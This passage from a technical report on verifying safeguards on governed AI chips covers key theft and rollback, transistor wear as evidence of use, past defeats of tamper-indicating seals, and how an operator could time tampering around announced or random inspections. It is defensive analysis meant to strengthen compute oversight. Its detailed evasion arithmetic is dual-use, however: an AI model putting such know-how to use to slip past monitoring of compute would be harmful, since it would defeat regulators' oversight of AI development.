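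The same method could protect the snapshots in Shavit's scheme for checking what a chip computed. Petrie and Aarne describe a version in which the chip securely stores only the snapshots' fingerprints, and the developer supplies the full snapshots during an audit. Sending the fingerprints to the regulator immediately would protect them from rollback too.

Spreading the counter over several machines is another option. A system called ROTE keeps counters in the memory of a group of computers, though *Trust Management as a Service* reports that people consider this less robust than a hardware counter. An operator who owns the whole group could reset all the machines together, so at least one of them has to be outside the operator's control.

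### After someone steals a key

A restored chip can pass every test on day 90 even though the operator has a copy of its key that still works on day 91. The regulator also rarely knows when the operator stole the key, so it can't tell which of the earlier reports came from the chip.

Replacing the key can stop future forgeries. The regulator rejects the old key and registers a new one, preferably while an inspector is connected to the chip. If the chip instead requests its new key remotely and proves its identity with the old one, an operator who has stolen the old key can make the same request and receive the new key. A key that the manufacturer fixed in the silicon can't be replaced, so if it is stolen, the regulator has to stop trusting that chip's signatures altogether.

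A new key is no safer than the old one if the attack still works. Intel can't repair the memory encryption on existing processors, for example, so an operator could extract the new key too. But if the regulator replaces the keys at every inspection, the operator has to repeat the theft on every chip after each one.

Replacing a stolen key can't make the old reports trustworthy again. A chip can limit the damage in advance by calculating a new key each day from the previous one, using a calculation that nobody can reverse, and then erasing the previous one. Someone who steals the key on day 40 can then forge reports for that day and later, but not for earlier days.

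The regulator's keys could also be stolen. A thief with the key that signs licences can issue an unlimited number, and the chips will accept them without any tampering. Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to sign, and using a different key for each batch of chips so that one theft affects only that batch. In his main design, the chip checks licences against a public key built into its circuitry. The regulator couldn't change this key after a theft, so chips in the affected batch would accept forged licences permanently. An inspector could at least see from an antifuse counter that a chip had used, for example, 170 licences when the regulator had issued 90.

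### Wear on the transistors

Transistors wear with use whether or not a safeguard is running. While a transistor is switched on, electrical charge builds up in its insulating layer and slows its switching. This effect, called bias temperature instability, partly reverses when the transistor is off.

A ring oscillator can measure the slowdown. It is a loop with an odd number of inverters, circuits that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the signal keeps switching. If each of the *n* inverters takes time *t* to switch, the loop's frequency is 1/(2*nt*). *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025) reviews many sensors based on this idea, in which a falling frequency indicates wear.

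Such sensors can help buyers detect recycled chips, which dishonest dealers remove from old equipment and sell as new. *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (2020) describes a design with one oscillator that is always on and another that the chip rarely uses. The difference between their frequencies indicates how long the chip has been running. On a governed chip, the designer could power the first oscillator only when the computing part is active. The difference would then measure how long the chip had spent computing.

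Ordinary memory can provide similar evidence on chips without such a sensor. When a memory cell receives power, it settles at 0 or 1, and holding one value for a long time makes it more likely to start at the other. *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) reports detecting nine days of ageing with error rates below 1 in 10,000, using the cells most sensitive to ageing. *Silicon Dating* (Williams, Lind and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that works without an earlier measurement of the chip but needs about a month of use to do better than guessing. After five years of simulated use, the method classified 84 per cent of chips correctly, or 92 per cent with knowledge of which software had run.

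An operator can't easily remove this wear. Six weeks without power reduced the accuracy by only about 7 per cent. Williams and colleagues estimate that reversing five years of wear would take about 2.8 years at 85°C on one microcontroller, but seven days on another whose memory supply an attacker can control directly.

The larger problem for an inspector is that wear slows as a chip ages. More than 60 per cent of the change over five years came in the first 4.6 months. It is therefore much easier to tell a new chip from a used one than to notice an extra 80 days of use on a three-year-old chip.

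### Can wear expose illicit use on a busy chip?

The best measurements of older, busy chips come from a particle accelerator. In *Switching Frequency as FPGA Monitor*, Lanzieri, Butkowski and colleagues (2024) studied 298 programmable chips (FPGAs) that had been in service for seven years. Over 280 days, the chips' circuits slowed by a median of 0.064 per cent. If they slowed at a steady rate, 80 days of use would slow a chip by about 0.018 per cent. The researchers' outlier scores imply a standard deviation of about 0.01 percentage points between chips.

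The table gives estimates, based on these figures, of how many chips an inspector would have to measure at two successive inspections to detect 80 days of constant illicit use. The inspector would compare these chips with an equal number whose use is known. The estimates assume that wear is proportional to use and that a difference of three standard errors is enough for detection.

| What the operator says the chips did for 80 days | Unexplained slowdown | Chips to measure in each group |
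|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because they were switched off | 0.018% | About 6 |
| Permitted work for 70 per cent of the time | 0.0055% | About 65 |
| Permitted work all the time | None | No number is enough |

Wear is therefore most useful for checking an operator's explanation of a gap in the reports. If 2,000 chips stopped reporting because they were off, they should not have aged like chips running at full load. Inspectors can't use wear to distinguish permitted training from illicit training that works the chip equally hard.

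These numbers are only a rough guide, because AI accelerators use newer transistors and run much hotter. Heat speeds up ageing, so a chip in a warm rack can show as much wear as a busier chip in a cooler one, and the operator controls the cooling. Some of the circuits in the particle accelerator even became faster, perhaps because a firmware change had moved the work to other parts of the chip. Methods for measuring wear on commercial chips without adding a sensor are also at an early stage. *Ageing Monitoring for Commercial Microcontrollers Based on Timing Windows* (2026) measures it by running a test program at different clock speeds, and says that few others have explored such techniques.

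To distinguish illicit work from permitted work, an inspector would need wear that depends on what the chip was processing. Drewes, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Pentimento*, found such wear on FPGAs. They held wires at a constant 0 or 1 for 200 hours, and could then tell which value each wire had held from tiny changes in how long signals took to travel along it. On a new chip, a travel time of 10,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) changed by 10 or 11 picoseconds. On Amazon's cloud chips, which may have been four years old, the change was at most about 2 picoseconds, but the method still worked, even after Amazon had wiped the chip for the next customer.

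The imprint is unlikely to reveal an illicit training run directly, because it forms where data stay the same for a long time, and training constantly changes the data in a chip. Drewes and colleagues also had to know where the wires were and load their own measuring circuit, which is possible on an FPGA but not on an accelerator with fixed circuits.

A designer could instead add a sensor and a long wire that holds a 1 while the safeguard is active and a 0 while it is disabled. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the imprint would fade. When Drewes and colleagues reversed the values, the wires that had held a 1 recovered in 30 to 50 hours, while those that had held a 0 took more than 200. An operator who knew about the wire could restore the chip earlier and wait for the imprint to fade. If waiting increased the restoration time in the example from five days to ten, the operator would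 still have 75 days of illicit compute in every 90-day interval.

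## How have seals fared when someone opened and restored them?

A seal is meant to show whether something has been opened, but it doesn't keep anyone out. People have used seals on cargo, ballots, nuclear material and athletes' urine samples, so there is a record of attempts to open and restore them. Governed chips would probably have seals too, perhaps on the server case or over a cover's screws, because simple seals are cheap and need no power.

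### Tests at Los Alamos

The largest set of tests comes from a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory led by the physicist Roger Johnston. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports on 244 designs, from inexpensive mechanical seals to electronic ones. About half were in critical use, including 46 in nuclear safeguards. The team defeated all 244 designs with basic tools and skills.

Johnston counts a seal as defeated only if someone removes it and then, without detection, puts it back or replaces it with a counterfeit. Attacks took a median of 43 seconds and an average of 1.4 minutes. Tools and supplies cost a median of $5 for a first attack and a few cents for each repeat. Devising an attack took a median of 12 minutes, though becoming good at it often took much longer. Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*, a web page about the same 244 designs,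 specifies that the attack times are for a well-practised person working alone.

More expensive seals were hardly any better. Each extra dollar added an average of 0.3 seconds to the attack. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia had earlier found a correlation of only 0.08 between price and attack time for 94 designs. Electronic seals were not substantially better than cheap mechanical ones. Johnston says inspectors often trusted the electronic reader even when the seal was obviously damaged.

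If each of the 2,000 chips in the earlier example had a seal that took 43 seconds to defeat, defeating them all would take 24 hours, or three working days for one technician. Such seals would add very little to the disabling and restoration times. They are useful only if inspectors can recognise a restored seal.

Whether a restored seal passes depends on how closely the inspector examines it. Johnston and Garcia, in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, sort attacks into four levels according to the inspection that the restored seal would pass. The last column of the table lists suggested equivalents for a governed chip.

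| Level | Inspection that the restored seal passes | Rough equivalent for a governed chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The usual procedure | Reading the seal's number and glancing at it |
| 2 | An unusually careful look at the outside | Comparing the seal with a photograph from its installation |
| 3 | Opening the seal and looking inside | Removing the seal and opening it on site |
| 4 | The best available forensic techniques | Sending the seal to a laboratory |

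The assessors put about 15 per cent of 289 attacks at level four because they knew of no method that would reveal them, though they acknowledged that nobody can prove no such method exists. The other 85 per cent fooled the usual inspection but left traces that a more thorough one could find. A regulator that sends some seals to a laboratory could therefore catch many restorations that its inspectors miss.

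Johnston says that about 60 per cent of the attacks have simple, inexpensive countermeasures. These more often involve changing how people install and check a seal than changing the seal itself. However, *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reports that users almost never adopt such changes.

Johnston's team also built seals that store a secret when installed and erase it when someone opens the container. A mesh that erases a key works on the same principle. An intruder has a 1 in 65,536 chance of guessing a two-byte secret. Inspectors have to report the secret, which also proves that they checked the seal. The favourable account of these seals comes from their inventors, though, and Johnston and Garcia themselves warn that developers find few vulnerabilities when they test their own products.

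### New Jersey's voting machines

New Jersey officials used seals to protect the firmware in voting machines, as a regulator might do with governed chips. In *Security Seals on Voting Machines*, Appel (2011) describes what he observed as an expert witness in a lawsuit over the state's electronic voting machines. Someone could make a machine miscount votes in election after election by replacing one memory chip, which took under seven minutes if the machine had no seals.

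The state kept changing its seals during the lawsuit, and Appel describes six arrangements, some of which it never used. In court, he removed and restored every seal in the third arrangement in less than 45 minutes, with little practice.

He also gave the judge two seals of the same type, one of which he had opened and closed again. She said she couldn't see any difference. After he explained what he had done, she could see the damage, which her written opinion described as visible but subtle.

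Princeton CITP's *Unpeeling the mystique of tamper-indicating seals* quotes Avi Rubin, a computer scientist who had experimented with tamper-evident tape. He believed he could tell peeled tape from untouched tape, but only "with great effort and concentration", and he hadn't seen election workers take that much care.

New Jersey's poll workers were supposed to write down the number of each seal they removed, but in a sample of 50 result sheets, only half had a seal number. When Appel and other observers watched five polling places close in November 2008, workers at two of them left the seals on the floor. Poll workers received two hours of training for the whole job, and the instruction manuals Appel read didn't explain how to inspect a seal. No county clerk refused to certify an election because of missing seal numbers.

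Honest handling also caused damage that looked like tampering. The fourth arrangement included a tape so sticky that the state's director of elections ruined nine pieces before he could apply one. Even then, the tape had gaps that an inspector could have mistaken for tampering. The arrangement used six kinds of seal in nine places, and Johnston testified that so many seals reduce security because inspectors can't concentrate on any of them for long.

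The judge ordered the state to write rules for using seals and to train inspectors by July 2010. In September, the state still hadn't chosen its seals. Meanwhile, other researchers had found ways to tamper with the machines without disturbing a seal. A software attack on a governed chip would also leave the seals undisturbed.

Appel thinks seals can work if the container is designed for them, they only have to hold for a limited time, attackers have limited access, and people have good reasons to report anomalies. Chip makers could design server cases for seals, and a regulator's inspectors would have more reason to report problems than poll workers did. But a data centre's operator has unlimited access to its chips.

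### Checking a seal on the spot

The IAEA has used a copper and brass seal since the 1960s. The seal closes a loop of wire around the item, and inspectors record the unique markings on its inner surfaces before they apply it. At a later inspection, they check the wire, cut it and take the seal back to headquarters, where staff verify it. The agency says it has distributed and verified over 15,000 of these seals during its inspections.

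This procedure compares each seal, away from the operator's premises, with a record made before the seal was used. The inspectors therefore leave before they know whether the seal is genuine. If a governed chip's seal fails this comparison three weeks after the visit, the operator has had that long to remove other evidence.

By October 2022, the IAEA had adopted a new seal that inspectors can check in place with a handheld device. Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* that checking seals in the field can make inspectors' work more timely. In a data centre, an inspector who found a bad seal could immediately open that server and examine more of the servers near it.

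On-site checks could also encourage the misplaced trust in readers that Johnston describes, and a seal that passes may never reach a laboratory. A regulator could reduce both problems by checking every sampled seal on site and sending a random few to a laboratory.

### The Sochi bottles

At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, athletes' urine samples went into bottles with caps that were supposed to be impossible to remove and reuse. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) later asked Richard McLaren, a Canadian lawyer, to investigate allegations that Russian officials had removed and reused them. *The independent person report* (McLaren, 2016) concluded that the Sochi laboratory had swapped samples so that doped Russian athletes could compete, and that the sports ministry had directed the operation with help from the FSB, Russia's security service.

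The International Olympic Committee's *Forensic analysis of Sochi samples* (2017) summarises the method that McLaren reported. Someone opened the bottles and replaced the urine with stored clean urine. If the new urine's density was lower than the figure on the athlete's form, they added salt to make it match. The swap could therefore leave scratches inside the cap from opening the bottle and too much salt in the urine.

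FasterSkier, a ski-racing news site, reported that McLaren's forensic examiner found marks on almost all the bottles McLaren sent. Some marks of this kind are visible only under a microscope or special lighting. In a second report, *Richard H. McLaren independent person WADA investigation of Sochi allegations* (December 2016), McLaren said that an examination of 44 samples had found 12 medal winners with marks inside the caps of their "B" bottles, which hold the reserve part of a sample. Three of the 12 also had physiologically impossible salt readings. Samples from two female ice hockey players contained male DNA.

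Marks on nearly every suspicious bottle are strong evidence of tampering only if such marks are rare on bottles that nobody has forced open. The IOC therefore needed a reliable way to interpret them. *Summary of the methodology development and the results obtained* (Champod, 2017) describes a method that the University of Lausanne developed with a Swiss anti-doping laboratory and had by then used on 127 questioned bottles.

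In November 2017, an IOC commission disqualified Alexander Legkov, who had won a gold medal in cross-country skiing. Athletics Illustrated reported that the decision relied on "conclusive multiple T marks" on his two bottles, which the commission treated as signs of tampering. According to FasterSkier, a second laboratory had independently confirmed McLaren's finding that someone had tampered with both bottles. Grigory Rodchenkov, the former head of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, said he had swapped Legkov's sample himself.

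Legkov was one of 39 Russian athletes who appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which published its reasons in two of the cases in April 2018. The court found that the bobsledder Aleksandr Zubkov had used a prohibited method, but it upheld Legkov's appeal. LawInSport's *CAS delivers two reasoned awards in the matter of 39 Russian athletes* reports that the circumstantial evidence against Legkov could not, in the court's view, make up for the lack of direct evidence. The Sports Integrity Initiative (2018) attributes the different outcomes to the salt content of the two men's stored samples.

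The Legkov ruling doesn't mean that nobody opened his bottles. CAS had to decide whether he had broken the rules himself, and scratches inside a cap don't show who made them or what the athlete knew. The standard of proof may have mattered too. Athletics Illustrated says the IOC commission decided on the balance of probability, whereas CAS had to be "comfortably satisfied", a higher standard under anti-doping rules.

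### From a trace to a ruling

For an inspection to have consequences, a trace has to survive, an inspector has to notice it and a tribunal has to accept it. If the chances of these are *e*, *i* and *t*, each one assuming that the step before it has succeeded, a tampered chip that an inspector examines leads to a ruling with probability

*e* × *i* × *t*.

In the earlier model, *q*, the chance of recognising a tampered chip, covers only *e* × *i*. With *q* at 0.5 and a sample of 50 chips, inspectors caught the operator at almost every inspection. But if a tribunal accepted only a quarter of their findings, the operator would continue for four intervals on average and get about 320 days of illicit compute instead of 80. The total could be higher, because a tribunal that rejects one kind of evidence will probably reject it again.

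Opening the urine sample bottles at the 2014 Sochi Olympics left marks inside the caps, but the people in charge of the bottles were part of the scheme and had no reason to report them. Independent examiners looked inside the caps only after a whistleblower had described how the samples were swapped. The case against the skier Alexander Legkov still failed, because the Court of Arbitration for Sport found the evidence against him insufficient. The first lesson for governed chips is that nobody who works for the operator should be responsible for checking the seals.

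The importance of the salt suggests that regulators should look for a second kind of trace. A mark changes the odds that a chip has been altered as follows:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the mark if altered ÷ chance of the mark if untouched).

Suppose 1 per cent of chips are altered, and inspectors see a suspicious mark on half of those and on 5 per cent of untouched chips. Only about 9 per cent of the marked chips are then altered. Suppose the inspectors also find a gap in the chip's log, which occurs on half of altered chips but only 0.5 per cent of untouched ones. About 91 per cent of the chips with both traces are altered. This holds only if the two traces have separate innocent causes, and a repair could explain both.

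A chip regulator would also have an advantage over the IOC, which had to prove its case against each athlete, whereas the regulator would be accusing one operator with thousands of chips. If ordinary repairs mark 5 per cent of chips, an inspector who samples 50 should find two or three marked chips. Finding ten or more would happen by chance only about once in 6,000 inspections, unless the repairs were concentrated in one batch of servers.

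An agreement could also make the operator responsible for every broken seal, whoever broke it. A tribunal then wouldn't have to decide what the operator knew. But saboteurs could exploit this rule. Appel points out that someone could cast doubt on an election just by cutting the seals, and a rival or an angry employee could likewise cut a data centre's seals.

### Training and false alarms

General experience with seals isn't enough to make someone a good inspector. At a conference on security seals, Johnston's team asked 72 tamper-detection experts to pick out the food and drug packages that an undergraduate had opened and restored. The experts did no better than chance. They may not have specialised in consumer packages, but the student had worked quickly with readily available materials.

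Inspectors can also become too suspicious. In another experiment, the team copied the clay seals of the ancient world and asked volunteers to identify the counterfeits. The volunteers were wrong almost a third of the time and called too many seals fake, even though they knew most were genuine. A side-by-side comparison would have helped, because the counterfeits were 7.5 to 9.5 per cent smaller than the originals. Johnston says inspectors rarely get a genuine seal to compare with. For governed chips, the regulator could photograph every seal and the surrounding hardware at installation and keep the pictures itself.

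Frequent false alarms make real tampering easier to hide. Johnston and Garcia describe burglars who set off a bank's alarm night after night until the police are slow to come, and then break in. An operator could similarly scuff the seals on hundreds of chips it hasn't tampered with and blame careless technicians. The regulator could respond by replacing damaged seals promptly and doing more inspections when an unusual number are damaged.

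A laboratory can sort out many false alarms if it doesn't have too many seals to examine. Fifteen marked seals in a sample of 300, the earlier figure for ordinary repairs, seem manageable. The regulator should mix them with untouched seals and not tell the laboratory which are which. The regulator would then learn how often the laboratory mistakes ordinary wear for tampering, which a tribunal would probably want to know.

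### Which restorations get counted?

Johnston's results may overstate the risk. His team were specialists who studied the seals, practised the attacks and reported how quickly a skilled person could carry them out. Few smugglers or dishonest technicians would be as capable, although a state might be. Sponsors also rarely paid for blind tests, in which inspectors don't know which seals the team has attacked, so the team often had to judge for itself what an inspector would miss.

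In other ways, the tests may understate the risk. Johnston and Garcia say that organisations often sent their best inspectors, who were unusually alert because they knew they were taking part in a test. The team also had limited time and money, whereas an operator preparing to misuse thousands of chips could spend months on a single type of seal.

Records from real use can't show how often restored seals escape notice, because they include only the restorations that somebody noticed. The Sochi bottles, for example, might still have a good reputation if no whistleblower had come forward. If a regulator finds two restored seals in a year, its inspectors may have examined about four such seals and recognised half of them, or examined about 200 and recognised one in a hundred.

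A regulator could estimate how often its inspectors recognise altered chips by secretly placing some among the chips they examine. If the inspectors identified all 30 altered chips in such a test, the regulator could be about 95 per cent confident that they recognise at least 90 per cent of such chips. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which people try to get around a verification scheme, and these exercises could supply the altered chips. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of tampering the testers had thought of.

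## Should inspections be scheduled, random or unannounced?

If inspectors can tell that a chip has been tampered with and restored, they have some freedom over when they visit, because the evidence lasts. Otherwise, they have to arrive while the safeguard is disabled or while the operator is still restoring the chips. Their chance of doing so depends on whether the operator can predict the date of the visit and on how much notice the operator gets, two things people often confuse.

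A regulator could choose inspection dates at random and still notify the operator two weeks before each visit, so the operator would never have to guess them. A regulator could also announce that inspectors will come in the first week of March without giving the day or hour. The operator would then know roughly when to expect the visit, but not exactly when to have the chips ready.

### Random dates with long notice

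The notice time, *n*, runs from when the operator learns of an inspection until the inspector reaches the chips. Let *r* be the time the operator needs to restore tampered chips. If tampering leaves no trace and *n* ≥ *r*, randomizing the inspection date does not help, because the operator can misuse the chips until it receives notice, then restore them in time to pass.

In the running example, the operator misuses 2,000 of its 10,000 chips and needs five days to disable them and five to restore them. Four random visits a year, each with at least five days' notice, would take up about 40 days and leave about 325 for illicit compute. Inspections on a known date every 90 days would leave about 320, so randomizing the dates makes almost no difference.

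A site's operator may also learn of an unannounced inspection in advance. Inspectors from abroad need flights and hotels, and may need visas, so the host government or an airline employee could warn the operator. The regulator can reduce this risk by keeping inspectors in the country permanently, or by sending them there often enough for other reasons that their arrival reveals little.

The operator may also try to gain time after the inspectors arrive by insisting on a safety briefing or failing to find someone with the right key. An agreement therefore needs a maximum wait between the gate and the racks, and should treat a longer wait as a failed inspection.

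### How short does the notice have to be?

Inspectors can give some notice, as long as it is short enough to leave a noticeable number of chips unrestored. Suppose the operator's crew restores 400 chips a day, the inspector examines 50 of the 10,000 chips, and any chip not yet restored is easy to recognise, perhaps because wires are still attached.

| Notice | Altered chips left when the inspector arrives | Chance of detection |
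|---|---|---|
| 5 days or more | 0 | 0 |
| 4.5 days | 200 | 64% |
| 4 days | 400 | 87% |
| 2 days | 1,200 | 99.8% |
| None | 2,000 | Almost 100% |

An operator that expects short notice will tamper with fewer chips, so that its crew can always restore them in time. With one day's notice, it can misuse 400 chips, which would take about two years to perform 10²⁵ operations. With two hours' notice, a crew of 100 could restore 100 chips at two technician-hours each, and those would take about eight years.

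Visits at night or at weekends make this harder still. To have 100 technicians on duty at all hours, the operator would need about 420 people working 40-hour weeks, all of whom would know about the tampering.

These figures hold only if restoration is slow manual work. If the operator disabled the safeguard through firmware, it might restore thousands of chips while the inspector is signing in. No realistic notice period would be short enough to prevent that. The regulator would need the chips' own records, or a check that begins before inspectors reach the building.

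The same reasoning applies to the misuse of uranium enrichment plants between visits. An unannounced visit would help only if inspectors reached the equipment before the operator could remove the undeclared uranium. Pipes and cylinders take time to move, so inspectors arriving at short notice are probably more likely to catch this misuse than a firmware attack.

### Unannounced visits at a constant rate

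Suppose the regulator can inspect a data centre without notice, and each morning it decides at random whether to visit that day, with a 4 in 365 chance of doing so. It will make four visits a year on average, but neither the operator nor the regulator will know the dates in advance.

If *λ* is the average number of visits a year and the operator needs *E* days to disable, use and restore its chips, the chance that a visit interrupts it is

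1 − e^(−*λE*/365).

If inspections happen at random times and average four a year, the chance that at least one falls within a 90-day tampering cycle is about 63 per cent. If the operator knows the quarterly dates, the chance is zero because it can fit the cycle between visits. Under random inspections, an operator that attempts four cycles in a row has only about a 2 per cent chance of finishing them all without a visit.

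The formula assumes that any visit during the cycle exposes the operator. If a visit does so only with probability *c*, because news of some visits leaks or the inspector overlooks altered chips, *cλ* replaces *λ*. If the operator learns of half the visits in time to restore its chips, the chance of interruption over 90 days falls from 63 to 39 per cent.

A constant rate is useful because the operator learns nothing from a visit about when the next one will come. At four visits a year, the chance of a visit in the next week is about 7 per cent, whether the last one was yesterday or six months ago. The smuggler who reportedly installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data centre for the inspectors and then shipped them to China needed to know that nobody would return soon. At this rate, he would have faced a 28 per cent chance of another visit within 30 days.

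An operator can safely tamper with its chips after each inspection if the regulator makes only one unannounced visit per quarter, on a random day. A regulator might prefer this schedule because it spreads the work evenly. If the inspectors come on day 10 of a 90-day quarter, the operator knows that they won't return until the next quarter. On average, 45 days remain after the visit. Allowing for the quarters in which too little time is left to disable and restore the chips, the operator gets about 36 days of illicit compute per quarter without any risk. Over a year, its 2,000 chips would perform 9.8 × 10²⁴ operations in this time, just short of the EU AI Act's threshold.

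| How the regulator chooses its dates | Days of illicit compute a year without risk of interruption |
|---|---|
| A known date every 90 days | About 320 |
| Random dates with at least five days' notice | About 325 |
| One unannounced visit on a random day in each quarter | About 142 |
| Unannounced visits at a constant rate of four a year | 0 |

The drawback of a constant rate is that some sites will go a long time without a visit. A given data centre has a 2 per cent chance of getting no visit in a year. With 40 data centres, the chance that at least one gets none is about 52 per cent, which a regulator might find hard to explain to the public.

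The inspectors could promise to visit every site at least once every six months, in addition to the random visits. This does no harm, because there is still no period in which the operator knows that nobody will come. A limit on the number of visits can create such a period. If an agreement allows at most four visits a year and the inspectors have used all four by the end of September, the operator knows that nobody will come for the next three months.

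### Would shorter episodes help the operator?

An operator's risk of a random visit while its chips are altered depends on the total time they spend in that state, so splitting the same amount of tampering into short episodes doesn't reduce the risk. If each nine-day episode has a 90.6 per cent chance of escaping a visit, the chance that ten separate episodes all escape is 0.906¹⁰, or 37 per cent, the same as for a single episode of 90 days.

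Splitting the work into several episodes usually increases the risk of interruption, because the operator has to disable and restore the chips each time. The operator in the example needs 90 days to get 80 days of illicit compute in one episode. It needs 160 days to get the same amount in eight episodes of ten days' use each, which raises the chance of interruption from 63 to 83 per cent.

An operator could instead disable the safeguards once and carry on until the inspectors arrive. With four unannounced visits a year, it would get about 86 days of illicit compute on average before being caught, almost the same as the 85 days it gets under a 90-day schedule when tampering leaves a lasting trace. Unannounced visits can therefore partly make up for the lack of a trace, because the operator can expect to get away with tampering only until the next visit.

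There is a wide spread around the average, though. The operator in the example needs about 145 days of illicit compute to reach 10²⁵ operations, and larger sites need much less time. The table shows the chance that an unannounced visit comes before the operator finishes, excluding the time spent disabling the chips.

| Misused chips | Days needed for 10²⁵ operations | 4 visits a year | 12 visits a year | 52 visits a year |
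|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 145 | 80% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 58 | 47% | 85% | Over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 3 | 3% | 9% | 35% |

Monthly unannounced visits would be a serious obstacle to an operator with a few thousand chips. For the largest clusters, even weekly visits would usually come too late, unless the operator had to tamper with the chips by hand.

### What inspection games assume

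Mathematicians have studied this kind of contest, called an inspection game, since the 1960s. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes the simplest version, in which one person decides whether to break a rule while an inspector decides whether to check. The rule-breaker gains 2 if nobody checks and loses 1 if caught. The inspector gains 1 for catching a violation, loses 2 for missing one, and loses 1 for checking somebody who has complied.

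If the inspector always checked, the inspected party would always comply and the checks would be wasted, but without any checks it would always break the rule. Both sides therefore have to randomise. With these payoffs, the inspector checks two-thirds of the time and the inspected party breaks the rule a quarter of the time.

The general version of the game includes the chance, *d*, that an inspection catches a violation. Kolokoltsov and colleagues note that such games usually require that someone certain to be inspected prefers to comply. The penalty must therefore be larger than the gain from a violation multiplied by (1 − *d*)/*d*. If inspections catch half of violations, the penalty only has to exceed the gain. If they catch one in ten, it must exceed nine times the gain, and if they catch one in a hundred, 99 times. If the operator can always restore its chips before the inspectors reach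 them, *d* is zero and no penalty is large enough.

Melvin Dresher's game adds time by giving the inspector a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods. The operator can count the visits and chooses at most one period in which to break the rule. The inspector catches the operator only by visiting in that period. This assumption suits reversible tampering well because it implies that a violation leaves no evidence for a later visit to find.

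Von Stengel (2016) generalises Dresher's game in *Recursive Inspection Games* to allow several violations with different rewards. The operator keeps the reward from each successful violation even if an inspector catches it later, much as an operator keeps a saved model. If *w* periods and *v* visits remain, and being caught costs as much as a successful violation would gain, the inspector should visit in the next period with probability

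*S*(*w* − 1, *v* − 1)/*S*(*w*, *v*),

where *S*(*w*, *v*) is the number of ways to choose at most *v* periods out of *w*.

With four visits in 12 months, the chance of a visit in the first month is *S*(11, 3)/*S*(12, 4) = 232/794, or 29 per cent. If the inspector visits that month, the chance for the second month falls to 24 per cent, because only three visits remain. Otherwise it rises to 31 per cent. The operator's expected gain from a single violation is 42 per cent of the value of a successful one. If it knew the four dates in advance, it would get the full value every time.

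An operator that wants to train a large model needs many months of compute. Suppose it gains nothing until it has completed five months of illicit compute, which don't have to be consecutive. By von Stengel's formula, its expected gain is then only 4 per cent of the model's value. The calculation assumes that being caught in one of the first four months only ends the project, so any further penalty would make the attempt even less attractive. If the operator knew the four inspection dates, it would have eight months without inspections and would be certain to finish.

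Under von Stengel's assumptions, the inspector's best strategy in this game also doesn't depend on what the operator has already done. The inspector can therefore use it with governed chips, even though finding every chip intact in June doesn't show whether the operator misused them in May.

Other assumptions are harder to satisfy. The inspector has to be certain of catching any violation that occurs in the period of the visit. This fails if the operator gets enough notice to restore its chips, or if the periods are too long. With monthly periods, an operator could tamper for the first 20 days, restore the chips, and pass an inspection on the 28th. The periods would have to be shorter than the time needed to tamper with the chips and restore them.

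Von Stengel also considers an inspector who can commit to a random schedule, an idea he takes from Michael Maschler. The operator then does best to comply for as long as any visits remain, so the inspector does better than in the game without commitment. This gives a regulator a reason to publish the average rate of visits but keep the dates secret. The regulator could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the dates at the start of the year and reveal the dates at the end, so that the operator could check that nobody had changed them. But an operator could steal a list of future dates, and the regulator could avoid keeping one by deciding at random each morning whether to inspect that day.

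### When early detection is the goal

Another group of games concerns how long a violation continues before the inspector detects it. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) extends a game by Diamond in which the inspector makes one surprise inspection before a final inspection at a known time. The operator tries to maximize the time between the violation and its detection.

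Suppose inspectors come every 90 days, and the regulator can make one extra visit in between. If the extra visit is always on day 45, the operator can start a violation just after either visit and have 45 days before the next. If the regulator instead picks the day at random using Diamond's solution, the average delay before the next visit falls to 90/e, or about 33 days. The extra visit always comes in the first 57 days, because a violation that begins later will soon meet the regular inspection on day 90.

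Rothenstein and Zamir allow for inspectors who miss violations or raise false alarms. If the surprise inspection misses half of all violations and never raises a false alarm, the average delay rises to about 55 days. If it misses nine in ten, the delay is about 81 days, so the extra visit achieves very little.

This schedule would work poorly against reversible tampering. The game assumes that an inspection can detect any earlier violation, so the operator can't avoid detection by stopping before the inspection. It also assumes that the operator notices the surprise inspection only if it raises an alarm, but people examining server racks are hard to overlook.

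An operator that can restore its chips would wait for the extra visit, which comes on day 33 on average, and would then know that nobody was coming until day 90. After allowing ten days to disable and restore the chips, it would have about 47 days of illicit compute in every interval, without risk. This schedule is ideal for finding lasting violations early, but it would give this operator more than half of the illicit compute it gets with no extra visit.

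Von Stengel notes that Avenhaus and Canty also studied inspections over time in which early detection matters. According to Kolokoltsov and colleagues, Avenhaus and Canty worked with Rothenstein on a game in which the inspector has to detect a violation within a fixed time. The IAEA's goals for timely detection are deadlines of this kind. Such deadlines would help with governed chips only if the violation were still detectable when the inspector came.

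Lu's *A Model for Randomized Unannounced Inspections at Any Time* proposes a way for the IAEA to meet its timeliness and detection-probability goals with inspections that can begin at any moment. Lu estimates that this could save significant inspection resources. The model is meant to apply beyond nuclear material, but the savings might be smaller for governed chips, because an inspection cannot detect tampering that has already been reversed without a trace.

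If tampering leaves a lasting trace that inspectors can recognise, scheduled visits every 90 days guarantee detection within 90 days. Random visits at the same average rate have about the same average delay but no maximum, with a 14 per cent chance of no visit in 180 days. Scheduled visits are also better suited to slow work, such as opening seals or removing chips for a laboratory, because the operator can plan for the interruption. An unannounced visit can be much shorter if inspectors mainly need to see whether anything is attached to the servers or whether the safeguards are running.

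### The Chip Security Act

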